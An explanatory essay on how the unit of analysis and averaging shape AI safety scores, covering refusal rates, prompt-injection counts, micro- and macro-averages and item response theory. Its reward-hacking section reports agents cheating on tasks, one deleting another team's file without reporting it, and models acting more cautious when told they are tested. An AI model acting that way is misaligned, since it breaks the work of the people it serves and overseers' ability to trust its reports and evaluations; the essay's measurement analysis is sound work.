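# Choosing the Unit of Analysis in AI Safety Evaluations, and the Errors Aggregation Causes

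## From single responses to a safety score

A safety evaluation of a language model tests how the model behaves when a request, or the situation around it, could lead to harm. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts, collects the responses, and has a person or a second model judge each one safe or unsafe. The published result is usually an average of those judgements. Developers cite the averages when they release a model. Buyers, regulators and journalists cite them later, often to support a claim about something else, such as what will happen when one user sends one message. The unit of analysis is the thing a conclusion is about: a response, a prompt, a category of requests, a model or a user. Much of the confusion over safety scores comes from changing that unit partway through an argument.

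In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests. (A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.) The model was working as a coding agent, without the extra safeguards of the deployed product. Anthropic ran each of the 61 test prompts ten times, for a total of 610 responses, of which 551 were refusals and 59 were failures to refuse.

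That count is the literal reading of 90.3%. A reader could also take it to mean that the model reliably refuses nine malicious prompts in ten and complies with the tenth, or that every malicious prompt has a 90.3% chance of refusal each time someone sends it. The percentage is compatible with both. If the failures were concentrated on as few prompts as possible, six prompts would account for all 59, and the model would have refused the other 55 every time. If they were spread as evenly as possible, the model would have failed once on each of 59 prompts and never on the other two. The odds that one particular malicious request succeeds are very different in the two cases. Other readings extend beyond the test, to malicious coding requests in general, to the people who use the product, or to how "safe" the model is.

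The same system card reports two counts for prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in material that an AI agent will read. One test made ten attempts at each of 110 web browser scenarios. Attacks on Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 under different safeguards, succeeded in 2.64% of attempts (29 of 1,100) and at least once in 9.1% of scenarios (10 of 110). In those ten scenarios, 29 of 100 attempts succeeded, and none of the 1,000 attempts in the other scenarios did, so 2.64% describes neither group well. The choice of count can even change which model looks better. In a computer-use test with 14 scenarios, two attacks out of 2,800 succeeded against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios, while five succeeded against Claude Opus 5, all in one scenario. Fable 5.1 therefore looks better by attempts and Opus 5 by scenarios, though Anthropic rightly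 treats the gap in attempts as noise.

Few evaluations report both counts. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks (fixed sets of prompts with a scoring rule) and found that they often use the same familiar name for scores that differ in their units, judges and ways of averaging. For attack success, some benchmarks count every success, some count distinct strategies, and some grade severity. Solanke argues this from examples and doesn't count how often it happens. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. It recommends calling such a proportion an observed frequency rather than a probability, and the 90.3% should be described the same way.

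### The levels of an evaluation

The smallest unit is the response, one output of the model to one prompt. The evaluator actually records a judgement of the response, and the judge matters a good deal. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve wordings of the instructions to a single judge model, and the share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

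When an evaluator samples a prompt repeatedly, the share of responses judged unsafe is that prompt's failure rate. Two sets of prompts can have the same average but quite different failure rates on individual prompts. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarises the US standards institute's publication on evaluation statistics, gives a similar example from reasoning tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are valid. But the models were more consistent across repeated tries at the same table problem, and varied more from one table problem to another, than they did on the arguments. An evaluator who collects only one response per prompt cannot detect this difference. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) collected one response per prompt, with the models set to give their most repeatable output. That is reasonable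 for a study that compares 169 models, but it leaves open how often a given prompt would fail on a second try.

Prompts in turn come in families, each made from one template, scenario or source, and members of a family tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic's test on influence operations has sixteen scenarios with ten conversations generated from each, so its 160 conversations are based on only sixteen underlying ideas. A category is a group of prompts that the designer defines, usually by type of harm or type of request. In real test sets, each level doesn't always fit inside the next. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine task types, which matches one pair for every combination of topic and task type. If the set was built that way, every topic appears in every task type, and the set can be divided equally well by either.

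Above the categories come the benchmark and the model, but a score reported for a model may not describe that model alone. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes a benchmark result as an observation that a model, an instrument and a protocol generate at a certain time, not an intrinsic property of the model. In one of Anthropic's coding tests, prompt injections succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1. But a safety classifier had diverted 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure is a fair description of the system a customer would use, but it is almost useless as a description of the new model.

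### Messages, conversations and users

In actual use, the unit can be a message, a conversation, or a user, who may have hundreds of conversations. A single bad message can make a whole conversation count as a failure, so the failure rate tends to rise as the unit grows.

On requests about suicide and self-harm, with no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Anthropic judged 99.30% of Fable 5.1's single replies harmless. In longer conversations, the model behaved appropriately throughout in only 60%, give or take 14 points. If each turn independently had the single replies' 0.7% failure rate, length alone would explain the drop only if conversations ran to about 73 turns. The two tests also differ in more than the unit of analysis. In the longer one, a synthetic user follows a specification of persona, objectives and tactics, and the grader applies a rubric made for that risk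 area.

Repeated attempts raise the same issue. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood indirect prompt injections in 99.79% of queries, averaged query by query. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, the card uses a stricter count, in which the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n* attempts. To illustrate the difference, if queries were independent, a 99.79% rate per query would give the model an 81% chance of withstanding a hundred in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn and some targets are much easier to attack than others, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

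Developers also report how often safeguards trigger, again at different levels. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports that safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A LessWrong commentary, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, discusses one safeguard that triggered in 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organizations. If each organization had sent a thousand queries and the triggers had fallen at random, about 26% of organizations would have met at least one. If organizations do send roughly that many queries, a small group met nearly all the triggers, and the per-query rate overstates how often most organizations met the safeguard and understates it for that group.

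### Observed, sampled, analysed, concluded about

The unit observed is whatever gets one judgement. The unit sampled is what somebody picked from a larger supply for the test. The unit analysed is what counts as one case in the calculations, especially the margin of error. The unit of analysis proper is what the conclusion is about.

In the coding test that produced the 90.3% figure, Anthropic observed 610 responses, ten to each of the 61 prompts the designers picked. Repeating a prompt doesn't add a new request to the test. The headline figure describes the model, but its margin of error depends on whether responses or prompts are counted as cases. If the 610 responses are independent, the 95% margin of error is about 2.3 points either way. If the ten responses to each prompt always agree, the test effectively has only 61 cases, and the margin is 7.4 points. The actual margin is somewhere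 between the two, depending on how strongly responses to the same prompt are correlated.

Data from people have the same structure. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) uses 68,371 model responses rated by 1,500 participants, about 46 each. It treats these responses as a complete, fixed population and estimates mean satisfaction within it, so each response is a valid case. For a conclusion about how satisfied people are, there would be 1,500 cases, and the analysis would have to take into account that participants who rated more responses weigh more in the average.

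### What a score is an estimate of

An estimand is the exact quantity, in a stated population, that the evaluator wants a score to estimate. For a single prompt it can be written down in one line. *Measured or Real?* (2026) splits a measurement of unit *i* on occasion *s* into a target and noise:

$$\hat{\theta}_{i,s} = \theta_i^* + e_{i,s}$$

The target $\theta_i^*$ is the average over all the occasions the evaluator intends to cover. If those are repeated responses to one fixed prompt, each scored 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the target is the prompt's long-run failure rate. In the language-model part of that study, rerunning a prompt gave identical answers, so the study averaged over different wordings of the instructions and orders of the answer options. Both targets are legitimate, but they are different, and "the failure rate of this prompt" could mean either.

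The main difficulty in interpreting a score for a whole benchmark is deciding which population it describes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes the empirical error, an average over the examples in the test set, from the expected error on unseen data. Inferring the expected error from the empirical error requires assumptions, including that the test data are independent of the model and that there are enough of them. NIST similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The point estimates may be nearly the same, but generalized accuracy has more uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the universe. Evaluators also need to define that universe. *Which population does a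 benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it the "declared universe", the set of units that a claim should cover. Evaluators have to declare one for safety prompts that experts wrote by hand, because those prompts are not a random sample of any obvious universe.

Some evaluators do not claim that their scores apply beyond the test. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing AI systems on business tasks, presents its score as a census of a fixed bank of tasks, with no sampling error, and states that the score is not a claim about business tasks in the world. Others reweight their results to match a different mix of tasks. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) explains that the same run can estimate success on the test's own mix of tasks or on another stated mix, and that a ranking for the first may not hold for the second. OpenAI built one of its main safety tests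 around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The test estimates performance on hard cases, which is useful for comparing models but does not predict how often users will meet a bad answer.

### Micro-average and macro-average

Most benchmarks have categories of unequal size, so somebody must decide how much each one counts. Suppose there are $C$ categories, that category $c$ has $n_c$ prompts with one response each, and that the judge finds $u_c$ of the responses unsafe. The category's failure rate is $p_c = u_c / n_c$. A micro-average gives every prompt equal weight, and a macro-average gives every category equal weight, whatever its size:

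$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_c u_c}{\sum_c n_c} \qquad\qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c p_c$$

Here are two invented models on an invented benchmark of 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Model A, unsafe | Model B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 800 | 16 (2%) | 32 (4%) |
| Harassment | 150 | 15 (10%) | 9 (6%) |
| Self-harm | 50 | 15 (30%) | 5 (10%) |
| **Micro-average** | | 46 / 1,000 = **4.6%** | 46 / 1,000 = **4.6%** |
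| **Macro-average** | | (2 + 10 + 30) / 3 = **14.0%** | (4 + 6 + 10) / 3 = **6.7%** |

The same responses give Model A a failure rate of 4.6% or 14%, depending on how they are averaged. The two models tie on the micro-average, but Model A's macro-average is about twice the other model's. The micro-average is the chance of an unsafe response to a prompt drawn at random from this list, four fifths of which is about fraud. The macro-average is the chance of an unsafe response when a category is drawn at random first, and then a prompt within it. Neither average is the failure rate in actual use unless users ask about these subjects in one of those two mixes.

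Real differences in size are larger than those in the table. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) lists AIR-Bench 2024 with 5,694 items, HarmBench with 400 and SimpleSafety with 100. Pooling the three gives AIR-Bench 92% of the weight. Averaging the three benchmark scores instead, as *IBIB* does with its suites of tasks, makes one SimpleSafety prompt count as much as 57 AIR-Bench prompts. Macro-averaging also assumes that the category rates are on a common scale, which may not be true. Anthropic warns against comparing its conversation scores across categories because each risk area has its own rubric.

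The mix of harmful and harmless requests also weights the score. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test favors permissive models when most of its requests are harmless and cautious models when most are harmful. It treats such weights as design decisions that need their own justification for each use.

None of this makes a group rate suspect in itself. A rate for a group is a valid statement about the group. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's overall rate of harmless replies to single requests was slightly lower than its predecessor's, mainly on requests about illegal substances. The overall statement is true of the test set as a whole. What else it licenses is the question, and it plainly doesn't license telling someone who asks about another subject that the newer model is more likely to give them a harmful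 reply. Three errors of this kind have standard names or measures:

- The ecological fallacy is to infer a relation between individuals, such as single responses, from a relation between groups, such as whole models.
- Simpson's paradox is a comparison that holds in every subgroup and reverses when someone pools the subgroups.
- Leverage is how far a given item or group can move a score, and the error is to read a result that a few high-leverage prompts decided as a finding about all of them.

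## The case for one score per model

Many decisions that depend on safety scores concern a whole model. A developer releases a model or holds it back, a company picks one from a shortlist, and a regulator allows or blocks one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that benchmark results already drive release decisions, leaderboards and marketing. The people making these decisions can't accept a model's good responses without also accepting its bad ones. They need to know which model is safer, or whether a model is safe enough, and they can act on one number per model.

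A formula makes the argument more exact. Let $p_c$ be a model's failure rate in category $c$, as before. Let $w_c$ be the share of a customer's requests that fall in that category, and $h_c$ the average harm that one unsafe response there would do. The expected harm per request is then

$$H = \sum_c w_c\, h_c\, p_c$$

A customer who wants the least expected harm should choose the model with the lowest $H$, regardless of the separate rates. A customer who rejects any model whose failure rate exceeds some limit in any category is also reducing each model to one number, the rate in its worst category. Even a customer who reads a dozen scores and picks a model without combining them has weighed them against each other, but without writing down the weights.

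This is a good argument for a composite that uses the decision-maker's own weights, but a weaker one for a published average, whose weights usually come from how many prompts the designers wrote. Some decisions also concern only part of a model's behavior. A developer who finds a weakness in one area can put a safeguard there and release the rest, as Anthropic did when it diverted some requests to an older model. But somebody who downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy) and runs it for employees may have no such safeguard. Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of the testing company Gray Swan, makes this point in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, and argues that such a user wants to know that the model is reasonably well aligned by default.

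### A cheating score for twenty models

Kolter was speaking about Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. Each of 20 models gets a single score, which is the share of runs in which it cheated, macro-averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, scores 8.0%.

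The best argument for averaging is that a single scenario gives very noisy results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. If a model cheats in a tenth of its runs in every scenario, five runs of one scenario would show no cheating 59% of the time, and the standard error of that scenario's rate would be 13 percentage points. Averaging 25 such scenarios cuts the standard error to 2.7 points, which is still large compared with the gaps between models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the tracker clearly separates it from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its difference from Gemini 4 Neon is doubtful.

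Averaging cancels only the errors that vary from run to run. If the judge misses the same kind of cheating every time, more runs won't help. The UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to check the full record of each run in its cybersecurity tests for cheating. Because that monitor may miss some cases, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives two of these rates, 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. They can't be ranked with Gray Swan's scores because the tasks and models are different.

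Like the 90.3% refusal rate in Anthropic's coding test, a low cheating score doesn't show how the failures are spread across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% means that its rates in the 25 scenarios add up to about 20%. It could have cheated in 0.8% of the runs of every scenario, or in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. Opus 5.5's rates add up to a little over 100%, so it could have cheated every time in one scenario and almost never elsewhere. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash could have never cheated in nine scenarios. Faisal describes the 0.8% as a share of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario in 25 is already 4%.

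The scenarios differ enough for this to matter. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A company that wants an agent to clean up shared storage should care far more about that scenario than about the average. Faisal adds that Gray Swan also publishes its data by environment (the 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments), so the company could at least check the results for the relevant environment.

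Defenders of a single score can argue that the average is evidence of a general disposition, which will also show up in untested tasks. Cawley (2026) makes this claim in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. Gray Swan's front page lists scores on chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating for three of its newest model reports. GPT-6.2 Astra does best on each measure, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and then Gemini 4 Neon.

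Three models, two of them from one developer, are weak evidence, and another of the tracker's benchmarks ranks models in a different order. InternetUA reports that Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on indirect prompt injection, with a 2.3% and 2.5% chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts. On cheating, the whole Gemini 4 family ranked behind seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Deciding whether safety scores reflect one disposition or several requires data from many more models and a theory of how a disposition produces individual responses.

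### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory (IRT) for human exams. It explains each answer by a trait of the test-taker and the properties of the question, and the administrators of the GRE and GMAT admission tests use it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, applies IRT to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 language models. The models are the test-takers, the prompts are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

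The study uses the two-parameter logistic model. Let $x_{mj}$ be 1 if model $m$ gives the response that the benchmark rewards on item $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model's ability, $\theta_m$, in this setting means its tendency to give the rewarded response. The item's difficulty, $b_j$, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. The item's discrimination, $a_j$, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability.

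Take two invented items, both with difficulty 1.

| Model's ability $\theta$ | Chance of passing, $a = 2$ | Chance of passing, $a = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 38% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 62% |

Passing the first item is good evidence that a model's ability is well above 0. Less able models often pass the second item too, so passing it is only weak evidence.

The formula also shows when a plain average is enough. If responses are independent once ability is given, the log-likelihood of a model's responses is

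$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_j \Big[ a_j x_j(\theta - b_j) - \log\big(1 + e^{a_j(\theta - b_j)}\big) \Big]$$

The responses $x_j$ affect the estimate of $\theta$ only through the weighted count $\sum_j a_j x_j$. If every item has the same discrimination $a_j$, this count is the number of safe responses multiplied by a constant. The pass rate then contains all the information about the model's ability that the responses contain, provided that one ability lies behind all the items.

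Prompts do not seem to discriminate equally well between models. Within every benchmark, the fitted discriminations vary by roughly a factor of ten, and likelihood-ratio tests reject equality on all eight. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favors equal discriminations on seven of the eight, but the study attributes this to the BIC's heavy penalty for extra parameters. A plain average therefore wastes some information by giving prompts that separate models sharply the same weight as prompts that barely separate them.

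Fitting the statistical model is harder here than for human exams, which have thousands of test-takers and far fewer questions. If an item happens to split the tested models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. To check for this, the researchers split the models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and measured their discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse, those items kept only 38% of their discrimination. After the researchers added priors, which pull extreme estimates toward ordinary values, the items kept 76%.

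### How few questions a score needs

If benchmarks largely repeat one another, a single score loses less information than it seems to. For example, the abilities estimated from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89 across models. The two estimates therefore share about 79% of their variance, so a developer who reports both benchmarks learns only a little more than a developer who reports one.

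There is a lot of repetition inside each benchmark as well. Under the two-parameter model, the information that an item gives about a model of ability $\theta$ is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\, P_j(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_j(\theta)\big)$$

An item is most informative when the model has an even chance of passing. With $a = 2$, such an item has an information value of 1, compared with about 0.08 for an item that the model passes 98% of the time. About 13 of the easy items would therefore give as much information as one item at even odds. Ten items with a value of 1 would reduce the standard error of the ability estimate to about 0.32, on a scale where the models' abilities have a standard deviation of roughly 1.

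Computerized adaptive testing uses this formula to choose prompts. It estimates the model's ability, gives the most informative prompt for that estimate, updates the estimate and repeats. The researchers fitted the items on three quarters of the models and tested the method on the rest. About ten adaptive prompts estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts, and recovered the full rankings with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.94. That saves 97% to 99% of the cost of running those benchmarks in full. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* also used adaptive tests and recovered full rankings with savings of more than 80%.

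The advantage of selecting prompts carefully shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows. At 50 prompts, random sampling estimated the full score at least as well as adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks. Even 25 random prompts ranked the models on refusing harmful requests with a correlation of 0.90, against 0.94 for a fixed set of 25 chosen prompts. This arguably supports the case for one score more than the adaptive results do, since almost any modest sample of these prompts puts the models in nearly the same order. But if a benchmark's score is a poor guide to behavior in actual use, a short test that reproduces that score will be too.

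### One factor or three

The other condition for a plain average, that a single ability underlies all the items, is less well met. The researchers estimated a separate ability on each of eight benchmarks for the 134 models with complete data. They then used factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that would reproduce the correlations between the benchmarks.

One factor explains 47% of the variance in that table and fits badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit, is 0.32, when researchers conventionally want a value below 0.06. Two factors explain 69% and three explain 77%. Three is the smallest number that passes another standard test of fit, but no solution reaches a good RMSEA, and some of the other criteria favor two. The study treats "at least two" as its firm conclusion and uses three to describe the data:

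- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (the Adversarial Humanities Benchmark), with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, and has a correlation of 0.65 with refusal strictness.

The labels may not describe the groups accurately. Do-Not-Answer consists of harmful requests but falls in the same group as a test of truthfulness. The groups also match how the benchmarks score responses. The four benchmarks in the first group use a language model as the judge, the two in the second use a classifier and a measure of text similarity, and the two in the third search for set phrases. Differences between the judges could therefore explain part of the separation between the factors. Scoring all eight benchmarks with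 the same judge would help settle this.

The trade-off within refusal strictness is the strongest evidence against a single score. Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Ability on it correlates at between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Averaging the three benchmarks as published partly cancels these opposing signals, and 25 adaptive prompts recover the resulting ranking with a correlation of only 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raises that correlation to 0.96. The reversed composite measures strictness very well, but it is a poor measure of what people want from a model because it gives credit for refusing harmless requests.

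This result weakens the decision-based argument less than it weakens the idea of a general disposition. A buyer can sensibly combine two qualities that trade off against each other, but has to choose the weights deliberately. Suppose one model refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 65% of harmless ones, while another manages 80% on both. Both models average 80% if the two measures count equally. The stricter model wins by 89% to 80% if refusing harmful requests gets four fifths of the weight, but loses by 71% to 80% if answering harmless ones does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* therefore recommends that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any total.

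Supporters of model-level scores can accept all this and still keep most of their position, because three scores summarize eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 items. The study's three fixed tests, one for each factor, use 75 prompts in total, under 2% of the suite. Someone choosing between two models can take in three numbers and decide which matters most.

### Differences between models and between responses

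The 77% is a share of the differences between models. Each cell of the factor analysis table holds one model's ability on one whole benchmark, so differences between prompts are lost before the analysis begins. The researchers had also removed every item on which all the models got the same result, since those items can't help tell models apart. A prompt that every model fails therefore has no influence on the factors, though it would matter to the user who sends it.

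IRT produces a probability for each model on each item. With only one response per prompt from each model, a fitted value of 50% means that about half of the models at that level of ability would pass. Each of those models could pass half the time, or half of them could always pass and the rest always fail.

Item-level results can also reveal behavior that a total conceals. In one experiment, researchers told models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only in their weakest category of harm. Caution in the weakest category alone raised the estimated ability only slightly, but it led models to pass hard items while failing easier ones. A statistic that compares each response with the one expected at the model's ability flagged 28 of 31 such runs, though it also wrongly flags about 10% of ordinary models. It flagged only 11 of 31 runs in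 which models were cautious on every item, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary model with a higher ability.

Even a full set of eight ability scores misses many differences between models. Of the 8,911 possible pairs among the 134 models, 41 were so close that a 40-item test couldn't tell them apart on any benchmark. Yet the two models in such a pair typically got different results on 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total. Some of these differences are noise, because when the researchers reran the same model, its results typically changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items and 25% of TruthfulQA items. If the other six benchmarks are as stable as Do-Not-Answer, noise would account for about 320 of the differences, leaving about 700 prompts on which two models with nearly identical scores really behave differently.

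## The case for reporting by category or prompt family

Two models with almost identical scores can still behave differently on hundreds of prompts. Supporters of category-level reporting expect those prompts to share something, such as a type of harm or a form of request, which would let an evaluator do more than list them. They therefore publish a separate failure rate for each group of similar prompts. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* similarly describes whole benchmarks as targeting "heterogeneous harm dimensions rather than a unified latent competence".

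Harms differ in kind and severity, but an ordinary pass rate counts an insult and real help with a chemical weapon as one unsafe response each. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those 36 give a principled justification for the levels. Reporting a separate rate for each category at least lets readers weigh the harms themselves. The expected-harm formula in the previous section also uses a failure rate $p_c$ for every category, so even a buyer who wants one number per model has to start from category rates.

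Deployers, the companies that build a model into a product, also face different harms from one another. The maker of a homework app needs to know how the model treats children, while a bank cares more about fraud. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that overall averages often hide differences across domains, demographic groups and users' intentions, and proposes a leaderboard where users set their own priorities.

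Finally, a developer has to locate a failure before fixing it. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable in that area, and accepted that they would block some harmless requests. An overall failure rate would have given Anthropic no reason to be stricter there than elsewhere. Prompt families also help locate failures, because a model that fails on most versions of one template probably has a single weakness to fix.

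Developers already publish some results by category. Anthropic's standard tests of Mythos 5.1 cover its usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity, and the results were mixed compared with Mythos 5. OpenAI discusses agentic tasks, high-severity scenarios and users under 18 separately in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra.

### Disaggregated evaluation

Fairness researchers have reported results by group for much longer, and they call the practice disaggregated evaluation. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why it is needed. If a test set has 90 cases from group A and 10 from group B, a system that is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B has an accuracy of 90%. The paper also says that researchers have split face-recognition results by pose, lighting, race, gender and age since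 the early 2000s, and that the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trials to report results separately by race, gender and age.

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial systems that classify people's gender from photographs. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by gender alone or by skin tone alone would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. A safety test can miss a weakness in the same way. For example, a model may do well on short messages about self-harm and on long documents about other subjects, but fail on long documents about self-harm.

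A gap between groups can also have a cause unrelated to the grouping. NIST found that face-recognition systems missed more true matches for Asian people than for Black or white people. Barocas and colleagues point out that, by NIST's own account, the gap may come from differences in the time between the two photographs in each pair. Similarly, the self-harm prompts in a safety benchmark may be harder than the fraud prompts. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) shows that comparisons between subgroups can be invalid when the test data come from a biased selection, unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about how the selection worked. This is a serious concern for safety benchmarks, because their designers usually choose the prompts.

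### What a HarmBench average mixes

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain models' scores on HarmBench, the set of requests from the previous section. The study used item-level results for 81 models, all released by the end of 2025, from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of the five benchmarks could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but on three of them the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Only HarmBench, at 67%, left enough variation to analyse.

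Two language models graded each response on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only when both gave the top mark. That left 398 usable items, which HarmBench sorts by type of request and by subject. The request types are standard (199 direct requests), contextual (99 requests that come with a longer text or scenario) and copyright (100 requests to reproduce protected text). The subjects are seven harm domains, such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Copyright is a category in both schemes.

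If one attribute lies behind the responses, a statistical model with one factor should predict them about as well as a model with several. The alternative gives each language model a separate ability for each category. In the notation of the previous section, with $c(j)$ for the category of item $j$,

$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_{m,c(j)} - b_j)\big)$$

The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and compared its predictions with the hidden responses. They did this for five different splits of the data. Their main measure was log-loss:

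$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(m,j)} \Big[x_{mj}\ln \hat{p}_{mj} + (1 - x_{mj})\ln(1 - \hat{p}_{mj})\Big]$$

Here $\hat{p}_{mj}$ is the predicted chance that model $m$ passes item $j$, and $N$ is the number of hidden responses. A lower log-loss $L$ is better. The quantity $e^{-L}$ is easier to interpret because it is the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the predictions gave to the actual outcomes. The first row below is a baseline calculated from the 67% pass rate alone.

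| Statistical model | Log-loss | Typical probability of the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same 67% chance for every response | 0.634 | 53% |
| One factor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten factors, no preset categories | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Standard, contextual, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven harm domains | 0.255 | 77% |

The one-factor row shows the best of three single-factor versions. Another version did worse, at 0.470, probably because of a fitting problem, since a simpler special case of the same formula reached 0.330. The three categories predicted better than the best single factor in all five splits. In a separate check, the correlations between items also showed more shared structure than one factor plus noise would produce.

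Still, one factor, together with the properties of the items, accounts for about 83% of the improvement from the first row to the three-category model. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from a Stanford lab that studies AI measurement, reports a similar result for an even simpler one-factor model on the same leaderboard data. That model's predictions rank a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure 92% of the time. A HarmBench average therefore contains a lot of information about an AI model, even though it measures more than one attribute.

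Most of the separation comes from copyright. Ability on standard items correlates at 0.785 with ability on contextual items but only 0.451 with ability on copyright items, and contextual and copyright items correlate at 0.603. Among the seven domains, copyright correlates with the others at between 0.34 and 0.64, while most of the other correlations are between 0.65 and 0.85. Stewart and colleagues suggest that this is because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training, so a model could pass such an item without any tendency to refuse. They didn't test this explanation directly.

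They repeated the comparison without the copyright items, and separate factors for standard and contextual items reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278. This raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome by only about one percentage point. The improvement appeared in every split, so it is probably real, but a reader who sees one rate for both kinds of request loses little information.

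The loss is larger when the average includes copyright, because copyright makes up a quarter of the items. Suppose one model passes 30% of the copyright items and 90% of the rest, while a second passes 90% of the copyright items and 70% of the rest. Both score 75% overall. A customer worried about weapons or fraud should prefer the first model, and one worried about lawsuits from publishers may well prefer the second.

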